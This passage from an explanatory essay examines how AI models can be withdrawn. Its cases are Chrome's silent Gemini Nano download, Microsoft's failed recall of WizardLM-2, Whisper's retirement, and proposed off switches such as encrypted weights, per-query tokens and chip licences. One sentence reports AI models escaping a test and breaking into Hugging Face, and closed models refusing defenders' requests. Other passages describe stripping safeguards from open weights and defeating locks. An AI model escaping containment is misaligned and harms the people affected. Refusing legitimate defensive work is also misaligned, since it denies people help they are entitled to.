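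After Chrome deletes the model itself, it doesn't download it again until something requests it, but it can restore a model that a user has deleted. An Engadget reporter deleted the model's folder by hand for *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, and the file was back several minutes later.

### What Alexander Hanff measured

Few Chrome users seem to have known about any of this before May 2026. Alexander Hanff, who writes the privacy blog That Privacy Guy, reported on the file on 4 May, according to PPC Land (2026). Quartz describes him as a Swedish computer scientist and lawyer.

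Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated privacy check of 100 websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. A few days later he found 4 GB of model weights in the profile. To find out when they had arrived, he used a log in which macOS records every change to the disk. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, he set out the sequence for 24 April:

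- At 16:38:54, Chrome created a folder for the model.
- At 16:47:22, it unpacked the weights, at the same time as a routine update to its list of revoked security certificates.
- At 16:53:22, it moved the weights to their final place.

The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's records also showed that it had measured the computer's graphics memory and tried out the model once.

This is good evidence that Chrome can install the model when no person has asked for it, but it doesn't establish what started the download. Hanff attributes it to OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, a feature that Google had switched on for his profile. A website could also have been responsible. According to Google's guide, a site that checks whether the model is available can sometimes trigger the download if the profile has just started up and Chrome's AI scam detection is active. Hanff's profile was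 a day old and was loading one site after another.

The Engadget reporter found the file on one Mac but not on another or on a colleague's laptop. It appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* found no copy on any of its test machines running Chrome 148. These results are consistent with Google turning the feature on gradually for computers that met its requirements, and they don't support the claim that every copy of Chrome had downloaded the model.

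### Google's reply and the off switch

Google did not deny the automatic download. In a statement of 6 May, quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), it said that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that scam detection depended on it. It also said that since February it had been rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model, after which Chrome would "no longer download or update" it.

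The setting is a switch labelled "On-device AI", under "System" in Chrome's settings. *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*, a guide on a Windows forum, explains that turning the switch off deletes the model's folder and disables features that rely on the model. The switch does not affect AI Mode, the button in the address bar, which according to Hanff sends queries to Google's servers and never uses Gemini Nano.

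Engadget noted that Hanff had overlooked this switch when he wrote that home users had to use experimental settings or uninstall Chrome. But many users couldn't have found the switch. TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* reported that it had first appeared in Canary, Chrome's experimental version. In May, neither Android Authority's reporter nor heise online could see it on their machines.

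Hanff replied in a second post on That Privacy Guy that Google had shown the switch only after installing the file. His evidence for that order is weak, because according to his records one rollout enabled both the background download and the settings section. Still, users who get the switch and the download together have no chance to refuse in advance. Hanff mainly argued that the law requires users to opt in, so a way to opt out was not enough.

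Hanff also noticed that Google's description of the switch no longer included the promise that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". He suggested on That Privacy Guy that the promise had been false, was about to become false, or was one that Google's lawyers would not defend. But Google made a very similar promise in a statement to the press that same week, so the new wording alone is weak evidence that any data had left users' computers.

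### The legal claims

Hanff relies mainly on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive. As he summarises it, a company needs a user's prior consent to store information on the user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. This is his best argument, because it does not depend on whether the file contains personal data, and nobody had requested anything in his test. Android Authority thought Chrome had probably obtained permission for such files when the user installed the browser. That would not be enough on Hanff's reading, because consent has to be specific and informed.

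Hanff's claims under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, are less direct. That law covers personal data, and a file of weights that is the same for everyone hardly qualifies. Hanff answers that Chrome examines each user's hardware to decide who gets the model, and that the model may later process what people type. He has also alleged breaches of the Digital Markets Act, which limits the largest platforms, and of the criminal code of Malta, where he lives.

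As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced action over the download. In October, Hanff (2026) also alleged that around 30% of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface to recognise devices or profile people for advertising, without the consent EU law requires. If he is right, Google may have to restrict websites' access to the model, which it could presumably do without deleting anyone's copy.

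### Edge, Phi Silica and Apple's model

Companies have more control than home users because a Chrome policy setting, GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, lets an administrator block the model on every computer the company manages. Chrome downloads the model automatically unless the setting is changed from its default of 0 to 1. Under a US government security guide for Chrome, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), administrators check that the value is 1, so computers configured this way should never receive the model.

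Microsoft's Edge browser has a setting with the same name and the same two values, and administrators can change it while Edge is running. Home users of Edge may be as surprised as Chrome users, since Windows Central reports that Edge can also download a local model without their explicit consent.

Microsoft delivers Phi Silica, a small language model for its Copilot+ PCs, through Windows Update. Microsoft therefore controls the model through the operating system's update channel, and changing browsers would not help someone who wanted to keep an old version.

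Apple also ties its on-device model to the operating system, as part of Apple Intelligence. Users can free about 7 GB of disk space by turning these features off, according to Cuevas in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*.

Updates to models like these can break other people's work even when nobody intends a shutdown. LoRA weights are corrections to particular numbers in the base model, so they no longer fit if those numbers change. According to Google's guide, every new version of Gemini Nano needs new LoRA weights. This causes little trouble in Chrome, because Google supplies both and can release them together.

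Outside developers have a harder time when the model changes. When Apple opened its model to them in 2025, it let them train their own additions, called adapters, but each adapter worked with only one version of the model. Suppose a small company has trained an adapter that sorts legal letters for its iPhone app. If a system update brings a new model, the old adapter won't work with it, and the company must train and distribute another. Adapters for Phi Silica should have the same weakness because of how LoRA works. The insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o has a similar problem, but OpenAI at least gives it a shutdown date, while the app's users may install a system update on the day it comes out.

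### What a deliberate shutdown would involve

Google's guide describes no deliberate shutdown of Gemini Nano, so what follows is an inference from functions that Google documents for other purposes.

Google would stop offering the model for download, then disable the copies already installed. It can turn Chrome features on or off from its own servers, through what it calls the variations framework. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe one such change, to accessibility software on Windows, which Google enabled for a growing share of users. Google planned to pause the rollout if problems appeared, and let administrators opt out for a limited time. It could probably turn off the features that use Gemini Nano in the same way. Browsers that received the change would stop loading the weights, and the summariser would no longer be available to the recipe site.

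The model file could stay on the disk for a while. Chrome already deletes the model from computers that have failed its conditions for 30 days, so Google could change the conditions so that no computer meets them. To act faster, Google could release a version of Chrome that deletes the file at startup, or one that drops support for the model, as Chrome 88 did for Flash.

Unlike Adobe with its date check, Google would not need to have planned ahead, because it already has a working channel to its users and could decide on a shutdown this week. The disadvantage is that a browser has to be in contact with Google to receive the change. Several groups of computers would escape, at least for a time:

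- **Computers that are offline.** A geologist's laptop at a remote camp would keep a working model until it next went online. Flash's date check would have worked there. Chrome might still delete the model at the camp if the disk filled up, and the geologist could not download it again.
- **Computers with updates off.** A company that holds Chrome at an old version would not get a release that drops the model. Changes through the variations framework could still arrive, so the company would have to block those too. It would also miss security fixes for the browser.
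- **Copies outside Chrome's folder.** Chrome manages the file in its own folder, not a copy on a backup drive. But the owner of that copy would need another program that could run it, because an up-to-date Chrome would refuse.

A company can also turn off Chrome's component updates, the channel that delivers the model. Because this also blocks the initial download, it would help preserve Gemini Nano only on a computer that already had the model.

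If Google withdrew Gemini Nano, most users would probably lose it within weeks, because their browsers are online and update automatically. Google therefore has more control over the model than Adobe had over Flash, but less than OpenAI has over GPT-4o.

### Would a shutdown be fair?

Home users would have little ground for complaint if Google removed the model. They paid nothing for it, many never knew they had it, and the EU's right to end a contract would help them as little as it would have helped Flash users. Hanff, Google's harshest critic on this point, wrote that he would take it as a good sign if Google's next update "silently removes the unconsented installs" and asked for permission from then on. Such an update would be a mass deletion through the same channel as the installation he objected to.

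A shutdown would be harder on people who had chosen the model for a specific reason, such as privacy. A counsellor, for example, might use a web page that summarises client notes with Gemini Nano because the notes stay on the counsellor's own computer. A hosted model might write better summaries, but the counsellor would have to send the notes to a company's server, and might not be allowed to. Google warns web developers that the model can disappear at any time, but the counsellor has probably never seen that warning.

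Adobe's security argument does not apply easily to Gemini Nano, because removing Flash Player made most home computers safer, while removing Gemini Nano would take away one of Chrome's protections against scams. Google would need evidence that the model itself was doing harm. Even then, it could often send out a corrected version instead, since Chrome already replaces the model regularly. Adobe no longer wanted to maintain Flash, but Google still wants to maintain Gemini Nano, so it would need a better reason than Adobe had to remove the model rather than repair it.

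## WizardLM-2 and Whisper: models whose weights are already public

Google can replace or delete Gemini Nano because Chrome manages the file. No comparable software manages downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so its developer can only stop offering the download.

### Why a downloaded model keeps working

Suppose a translator wants a language model on a laptop and chooses the smallest version of WizardLM-2, which Microsoft researchers released in 2024. Ollama, a free program for running models at home, offers it as a 4.1 GB file. Once the file is on the laptop, answering a question works roughly like this:

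1. Ollama loads the weights, about 7 billion numbers, into the laptop's memory.
2. It converts the question into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights.
3. The result is a probability for every possible next token. Ollama picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

None of this needs an internet connection. The weights are numbers, so they can't check the date or contact a server for authorization. Only the program that runs them could do that, and Microsoft did not write that program.

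The translator could also use a different program. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the download page for a surviving copy of the largest version, gives instructions for Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and Docker Model Runner. Someone has also converted the weights for llama.cpp. Different groups maintain these programs, and their source code is public. If one program began to block WizardLM-2, users could keep an older release, remove the block or switch to another program.

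The weights therefore correspond to Flash files, not to Flash Player. Adobe could block nearly all Flash content at once because almost everyone opened it with Adobe's player. A date check in Ollama would stop only the Ollama users who didn't switch to another program. Flash users would have been in a similar position in January 2021 if several finished programs like Ruffle had already been available.

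Flash and AI models differ in which part is hard to replace. Flash Player was difficult to imitate, and Ruffle is still incomplete after ten years. With AI models, the weights are harder to replace because training them is expensive. An inference program is fairly simple by comparison and can run many models. The largest WizardLM-2 is a fine-tuned version of Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, so a program that runs Mixtral can run it too. A developer who publishes weights gives away the part that nobody else could easily rebuild, whereas Adobe shared Flash Player's source code only with licensees.

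### Microsoft deletes WizardLM-2

In an announcement dated 15 April 2024, the WizardLM team at Microsoft Research Asia presented versions of WizardLM-2 with 7 billion, 70 billion and 141 billion parameters. The team published the weights of the smallest and largest versions, then took them down within hours.

The WizardLM team apologised on 16 April, in a post reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024). It said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar material. The team was now completing that testing. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

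Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and from Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. The researchers' blog post also disappeared. But 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to both sites. Android Authority found that WizardLM's own Discord channel appeared to link to several copies.

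The withdrawal did apparently work for the version with 70 billion parameters, which the team had announced but not yet published. Two years later, Ollama's page still listed it as "coming soon". Microsoft doesn't appear to have re-released the other two versions. In June 2026, the team's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*, showed no public models.

Other people's copies of WizardLM-2 remained popular. The copy for llama.cpp had 65,887 downloads in a single month, according to the January 2025 version of Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B GGUF*. Ollama had counted about 615,400 downloads of its copies by April 2026, and in July 2026 the surviving copy of the largest version on Hugging Face still had 9,808 monthly downloads. These figures overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system may download a model many times. People can also use the model without downloading it. In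 October 2026 OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosting companies, still offered it for $0.62 per million tokens, according to its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

### Did the licence allow the copies?

WizardLM-2's licence almost certainly allowed people to redistribute the model. One person who uploaded the smallest version again to Hugging Face included Microsoft's original description, which lists the licence as Apache 2.0. That licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work, as long as they include the licence text and keep certain notices. Its copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Mixtral 8x22B has the same licence, so Mistral AI's rights didn't prevent redistribution.

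Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to license the model before the safety board approved it. People who downloaded it could have answered that they could not have known this, since the release looked like any other. No court appears to have considered the question. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The copies have been online under the model's own name for more than two years, so Microsoft has either not tried to have them removed or not succeeded.

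The missed test turned out to matter little. OctoAI, a cloud company, kept offering the largest version after Microsoft withdrew it and had a testing firm, Vijil, run 9,900 prompts through it. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model from which Microsoft's researchers had made it. The scores need some caution, because OctoAI had an interest in a good result and did not explain why an older Mixtral model in the same comparison got an overall score lower than any of its category scores. Still, WizardLM-2 passed at least 96% of the prompts in every category.

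WizardLM-2 is therefore strong evidence that a large company cannot take back published weights, even if it acts within hours. The case does little to show that this is dangerous, because Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed procedure and nobody seems to have found that it did unusual harm.

### Whisper after OpenAI's server stops

Whisper is an OpenAI model that turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI published its weights in September 2022 under the permissive MIT licence. In March 2023 it began selling access to a hosted version, whisper-1, for people who found the model hard to run themselves. In its announcement, OpenAI identified the hosted model as large-v2, a version it had already published, so customers have been paying for a convenient way to use a model they could have downloaded.

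OpenAI announced on 26 August 2026 that it would shut down whisper-1 on 26 February 2027. It recommends two newer hosted models, gpt-live-transcribe and gpt-transcribe, as replacements. On the same day as the shutdown, it will close the part of its API that translates recordings.

Suppose a local history society transcribes recorded interviews. If its program sends the recordings to whisper-1, the requests will fail from the shutdown date. If the society instead runs Whisper on an office computer, it could continue transcribing after that date, even if OpenAI deleted Whisper from every download site.

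The society could also move from the hosted version to the downloaded one. It would need a graphics card with about 10 GB of memory and somebody to install the program, but the model would be the same and the transcripts should be very similar. The insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o cannot do this, because OpenAI never published those weights. A volunteer could alter the home server for Moxie robots to recognise speech with a downloaded copy of Whisper, but the robot's conversation would still depend on OpenAI.

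Mistral AI retired its hosted version of Mixtral 8x22B on 30 March 2025, but its page for the model, *Mixtral 8x22B*, still links to the weights.

### What download sites and cloud companies can stop

A government or developer that wants to limit an open-weight model can still pressure the companies that distribute or host it. Most people get weights from a few websites, and few would know where else to look. GitHub made this point to NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, arguing that content posted publicly on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available largely through platforms. NTIA quoted the argument in a 2024 report on open weights.

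When one site removes a model, however, the files often move to another. Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the files. Users organised on Discord to save them, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Early notice helped people who depended on Flash, but when a site wants to suppress a model, early notice mainly gives users time to copy it.

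Sites also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had left up very similar models of Joe Biden. Some weights don't depend on a site at all. Mistral AI released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, where users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

Cloud companies have more power over large models, because few users own machines that can run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. That is roughly 380 times the size of the WizardLM-2 file on the translator's laptop. If the big cloud companies refused to run Kimi K3, most of its users would have to give it up or find a host abroad. A similar refusal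 for WizardLM-2 would not affect the translator, because the laptop can run it without a cloud company.

But a host will stop offering a model only if it is willing or forced to. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 even though it knew Microsoft had withdrawn it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban on models that fail safety tests could force Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to comply. MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

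Peng is probably right about small models but too pessimistic about very large ones. Regulators enforcing a ban could not find every 4 GB file, but a data centre full of expensive chips is hard to hide and its owner has a lot to lose. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside the United States are a gap and hopes that cooperation with China would close it. That would be difficult while Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

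### What licences, app stores and government buyers can stop

A developer who releases weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT gives up almost all legal control over how people use them. Meta's stricter licences for its Llama models forbid certain uses. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* lists an earlier model from the WizardLM team, WizardMath-70B, under the Llama 2 licence. Users of that model could lose their right to it through misuse, but Microsoft cannot withdraw the permission it gave to users of WizardLM-2.

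Meta can end its licence with a user who breaches it, but not simply because it wants to retire an old model. To enforce the licence, Meta has to discover the breach and take the user to court, which is realistic against an identifiable company but hopeless against an anonymous user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

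Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets people download, run and fine-tune the model, but large consumer products must credit it, and companies that earn a lot from reselling access need a separate agreement. These conditions are more practical than a list of forbidden uses because big companies are easy to find and have money to lose. They protect Moonshot's income but do little about misuse by individuals.

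Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, which keeps ordinary phone users from installing it but usually leaves it on phones that already have it. In January 2025 the chat app of the Chinese company DeepSeek disappeared from both stores in Italy while the country's data protection authority was questioning the company. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models to a computer.

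Governments can also refuse to buy or use a model. Several US agencies have restricted certain Chinese AI services, according to CDO Magazine, while private companies remain free to use them. A purchasing rule is fairly easy to enforce on an agency's own computers but harder to enforce on contractors, who may not know which model is inside a product they bought. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the rule.

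### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to extend such rules. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to replace it.

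Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (The Record), reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's recommendations include keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives.

The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That article found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and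 hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

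This evidence suggests that "years" is too long an estimate for a single company to replace a model. Technicians had to visit sites to replace Huawei's equipment, whereas a company can install a new model from an office. Replacing a model still takes work, especially if it is fine-tuned like Airbnb's.

The warning is more plausible for the economy as a whole. The committees found that much of the use is hard to track, partly because companies that download a free model receive no invoice from its developer. A government that ordered removal would first have to find out who had the models, then rely on each company to delete its copies. Neither the government nor Alibaba could disable those copies itself, as Adobe did with Flash Player.

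The lack of a contract also protects the companies. Alibaba could not cut off Airbnb's assistant by closing an account, and the committees acknowledge that running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of customers' data going to China. The companies would be more vulnerable if they came to rely on new versions. The committees believe that Chinese developers have started to make money from the dependence they created. If those developers began to charge for new models or keep the weights private, the copies at Airbnb and DoorDash would still work but would gradually fall behind newer ones.

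### Danger and independence

Critics of open-weight models see the main danger as developers' inability to recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could roll back its overly flattering update to GPT-4o but not the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

People can also change the copies. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A corrected version from the developer would not help, because somebody who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards will not install an update that restores them. Owners of unpatched copies of Flash, by contrast, were usually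 potential victims and had good reason to want a fix.

Supporters of open weights answer that users gain independence from the developer. In July 2026 Nvidia published a letter against "premature restrictions", arguing, among other things, that open weights keep customers from being locked into a single provider. By the end of the month, 77 companies and organisations had signed it. Many of them would benefit commercially, and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run such models. But the history society and many of the people who lost GPT-4o would agree with the argument about lock-in.

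Independence can also matter for safety, because a company with its own copy of a model doesn't need anyone's permission to use it in an emergency. That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported that it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence, apparently unable to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

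Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights give customers more control but rejected the claim that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

How much it matters that a model cannot be recalled depends on what the model can do. For Whisper, users' independence from OpenAI clearly matters more than the ability to withdraw it, since a speech recogniser helps many people and threatens few. A recall would matter more for a model that could give real help to someone making a dangerous virus, because no customer's convenience would outweigh that danger. The developer has to judge this before publishing the weights, when it knows least about how people will use the model. NTIA likewise concluded that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available.

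Many old models will fall out of use without anyone forcing them out, just as most websites abandoned Flash before Adobe blocked it. In May 2026 WizardLM-2 ranked only 240th in weekly use among the more than 400 models on OpenRouter. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old.

This gradual decline reduces the number of people a fault in an old model would affect, and they lose nothing because they leave when they have something better. It does much less to reduce deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without safeguards needs only one working copy, and an old one may be good enough.

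## Locked weights and licensed chips: proposals to build in an off switch before release

Adobe could disable Flash Player in January 2021 because installed copies already contained a date check. WizardLM-2 contained nothing similar, so Microsoft could delete only its own copies. Researchers have proposed ways to build a control point into a model, or into the chip that runs it, before anyone downloads the model or buys the chip.

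A date check like Adobe's would not work, because users could run the weights with a program that didn't have one. Casper and colleagues say that the content filters some developers release with open weights have the same weakness, since anyone who has the model can easily turn the filters off. The lock therefore has to be in the weights or in the chip.

### Encrypted weights

Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's model on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building. The company wants to be able to withdraw the model later. Encrypted weights would work roughly like this:

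1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The hospital downloads the file but cannot use it yet.
2. The hospital's chip has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip sends the company a signed report on its hardware and software, a step known as remote attestation.
3. If the report is in order, the company's server sends the key to the protected area.
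4. The chip decrypts the weights there and answers the hospital's questions.

The company switches the model off by no longer sending the key. A disconnected machine could keep running the model until it lost the key, for example in a restart. If the company wants a fixed end date, the key has to expire, and the protected area needs a clock that the hospital cannot set back the way some Flash users set back theirs.

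Some of the hardware already exists. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends a bill on tracking exported chips, notes that modern AI chips can already produce such reports and that major cloud companies use them. Encryption should not make the answers worse, because the chip calculates with the same numbers after decrypting them, but it slows the chip somewhat. It also excludes people without suitable hardware, probably including the translator who runs WizardLM-2 on a laptop.

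### Permission for every question

A developer could also alter the model so that it answers well only when a request includes a secret key. This needs no special chip, but it doesn't work as an off switch if the key never expires. Once the hospital has the key, it can use the model offline indefinitely, and it could give the model and the key to somebody else.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a stricter arrangement in which every question needs fresh permission. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", meaning that anyone can download the model but the owner can charge for each use and enforce rules. In the ideal version, the hospital's copy would work like this:

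1. The hospital's computer derives a short code from the question and sends only the code to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, it signs the code with a secret key that it never shares. The result is a token that is valid for that question alone.
3. The hospital enters the question and the token into its own copy of the model.
4. With a valid token, the answer is close to what the original model would have given. Without one, it is much worse.

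Cheng and colleagues set three limits. An authorised answer may differ from the original model's answer by no more than a set amount, an unauthorised answer must be worse by at least a set amount, and the extra computing is capped. If that cap is 0.1, an answer that used to take 10 seconds may take at most 11.

The owner can switch off every copy at once by refusing to sign. A hospital that lost its internet connection would also lose the model, except for questions it already had tokens for. The model needs its creator's signature for each new question, so it is hard to accept Cheng and colleagues' description of the released models as "independent of their creators". The hospital would gain privacy, but on the retirement date it would be in the same position as a customer using a hosted model.

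The privacy also limits what the owner can enforce. If the code hides a customer's question, the owner cannot tell whether it is harmful, but can still turn away a customer who has broken the rules.

### Can anyone build such a lock?

Cheng and colleagues explain that a lock fails if the program simply checks the token and then runs the model, because a user who has the whole file can remove the check and recover the original model. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would take as many resources as training a new model. The lock must also stop people from forging tokens for new questions.

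They prove three results about how far this is possible:

- **Perfect protection is impossible.** An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can always reconstruct what the model does.
- **A secure lock exists if a very strong form of program scrambling works for AI models.** Cryptographers call it indistinguishability obfuscation. The result says nothing about whether the locked model would be fast enough to use.
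- **Authorised answers help people copy the model.** Somebody who collects enough of them can train an imitation that needs no token. A number proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the imitator will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number.

Because of the third result, an owner who wants to keep control has to limit how many answers each customer gets, even though the owner earns money by selling them. The formula gives a number of answers that is enough to copy a model, but fewer may also be enough, so a limit below that number does not guarantee control.

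Cheng and colleagues expect the full version of OML to take years of research. OML 1.0, the more modest version they have built, uses fingerprinting, which means training distinctive responses into a model so that its owner can recognise a copy later.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a permission scheme for a company that sells access to a model. The company signs an agreement, receives a marked copy of the model and must obtain a permission string for each use. Outsiders, called provers, submit answers they received from the company's service. If an answer matches the marked model and the company had no permission for it, the company has broken the agreement.

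Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" and report that it adds negligible computation. But OML 1.0 only marks a model, which is much easier than locking one, and an unauthorised copy still works perfectly. The threat of being caught may deter a company that sells the model's answers to the public, but it would do little to deter someone who uses the model in private.

### One unlocked copy is enough

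A weight lock has to hold against everyone who downloads the file. If one person recovers the plain weights and publishes them, anyone can run them with ordinary programs, and the developer, like Microsoft with WizardLM-2, can't recall the copies. Flash had a similar problem when people repackaged the Chinese edition without its restrictions.

A lock that lasts a year could be worthwhile if the aim is to earn money, because newer models will have overtaken the old one by then. It is much less useful for preventing access to a dangerous ability.

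For that purpose, a developer may do better to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that this was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Users can undo current post-training defences in minutes. Filtering the data is not reliable either. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. But filtering doesn't require a key or a running server.

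Locked weights have one advantage over Flash's date check, which many people installed unknowingly. A developer could explain the lock before anyone downloads the model, and users who disliked it could choose another model. Downloading a model after such notice comes closer to the specific agreement that Virginia requires before a supplier disables business software.

Users could lose the model if the developer went bankrupt, as the maker of the Moxie robot did. To prevent this, the developer could leave the keys to the locked weights with a trustee, who would publish them if the company closed. Users could then keep the model, but nobody could withdraw it.

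### Chips that stop without a licence

Controlling chips avoids the problem of a single unlocked copy spreading, because chips cannot be downloaded. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for offline licensing, which other researchers had outlined earlier. The licensing is meant to make smuggled chips useless and to let a regulator stop the unregulated training of dangerous models.

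The licence is a small file. It names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of work, measured in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The chip would handle it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
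3. If so, it records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter. If not, it refuses to compute.
4. As the chip works, the meter counts down. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie would give the signing key to a regulator rather than the chipmaker, which might not want the bad publicity of refusing customers. Licences could also require signatures from several regulators. The chip never needs to go online. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the chips' identification numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand.

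The design fixes two weaknesses of Flash's date check. Setting back the clock would have no effect, because the chip counts its own work. Flash users could stay on version 32.0.0.371, but the chip would block any return to older firmware (the built-in software that controls it).

Nobody had built the system when Petrie described it. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features. Nvidia had also restricted cryptocurrency mining on its chips in 2021, which was probably harder than what Petrie proposed, because the chips had to recognise a particular kind of work.

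### A worked example

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running continuously at 2 billion cycles a second would use these up and stop after 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

Now suppose that on Tuesday the regulator learns that the chip's owner is training a dangerous model. It can refuse to issue another licence, but it cannot cancel the one in use, so the chip will work for almost five more days. If the owner has a spare licence, the chip will work for another 5.8 days after that. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing more.

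Smaller licences would allow a faster shutdown, but the chip may not have room to record them all. Petrie would store the record in memory that nobody can rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits of this to spare. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, the choice looks like this:

| Cycles per licence | Longest wait for a shutdown, with no spare licence | Licences per chip each year | Time until the record is full |
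|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.8 days | About 63 | 1.6 years |
| 3 × 10¹⁵ | 17 days | About 21 | 4.8 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 58 days | About 6 | 16 years |

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's simplest version, the chip loses the rest of its licence whenever the power goes off, so restarts would fill the record sooner. He also describes a version with no record, in which the chip requests new permission each time it starts.

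Short licences would also make honest owners more dependent on the regulator. If a cyberattack closed the licensing office for a week, every chip on a 5.8-day licence would stop unless its owner had a spare licence. But spare licences would also delay a shutdown the regulator had good reason to order.

### What chip licences would miss

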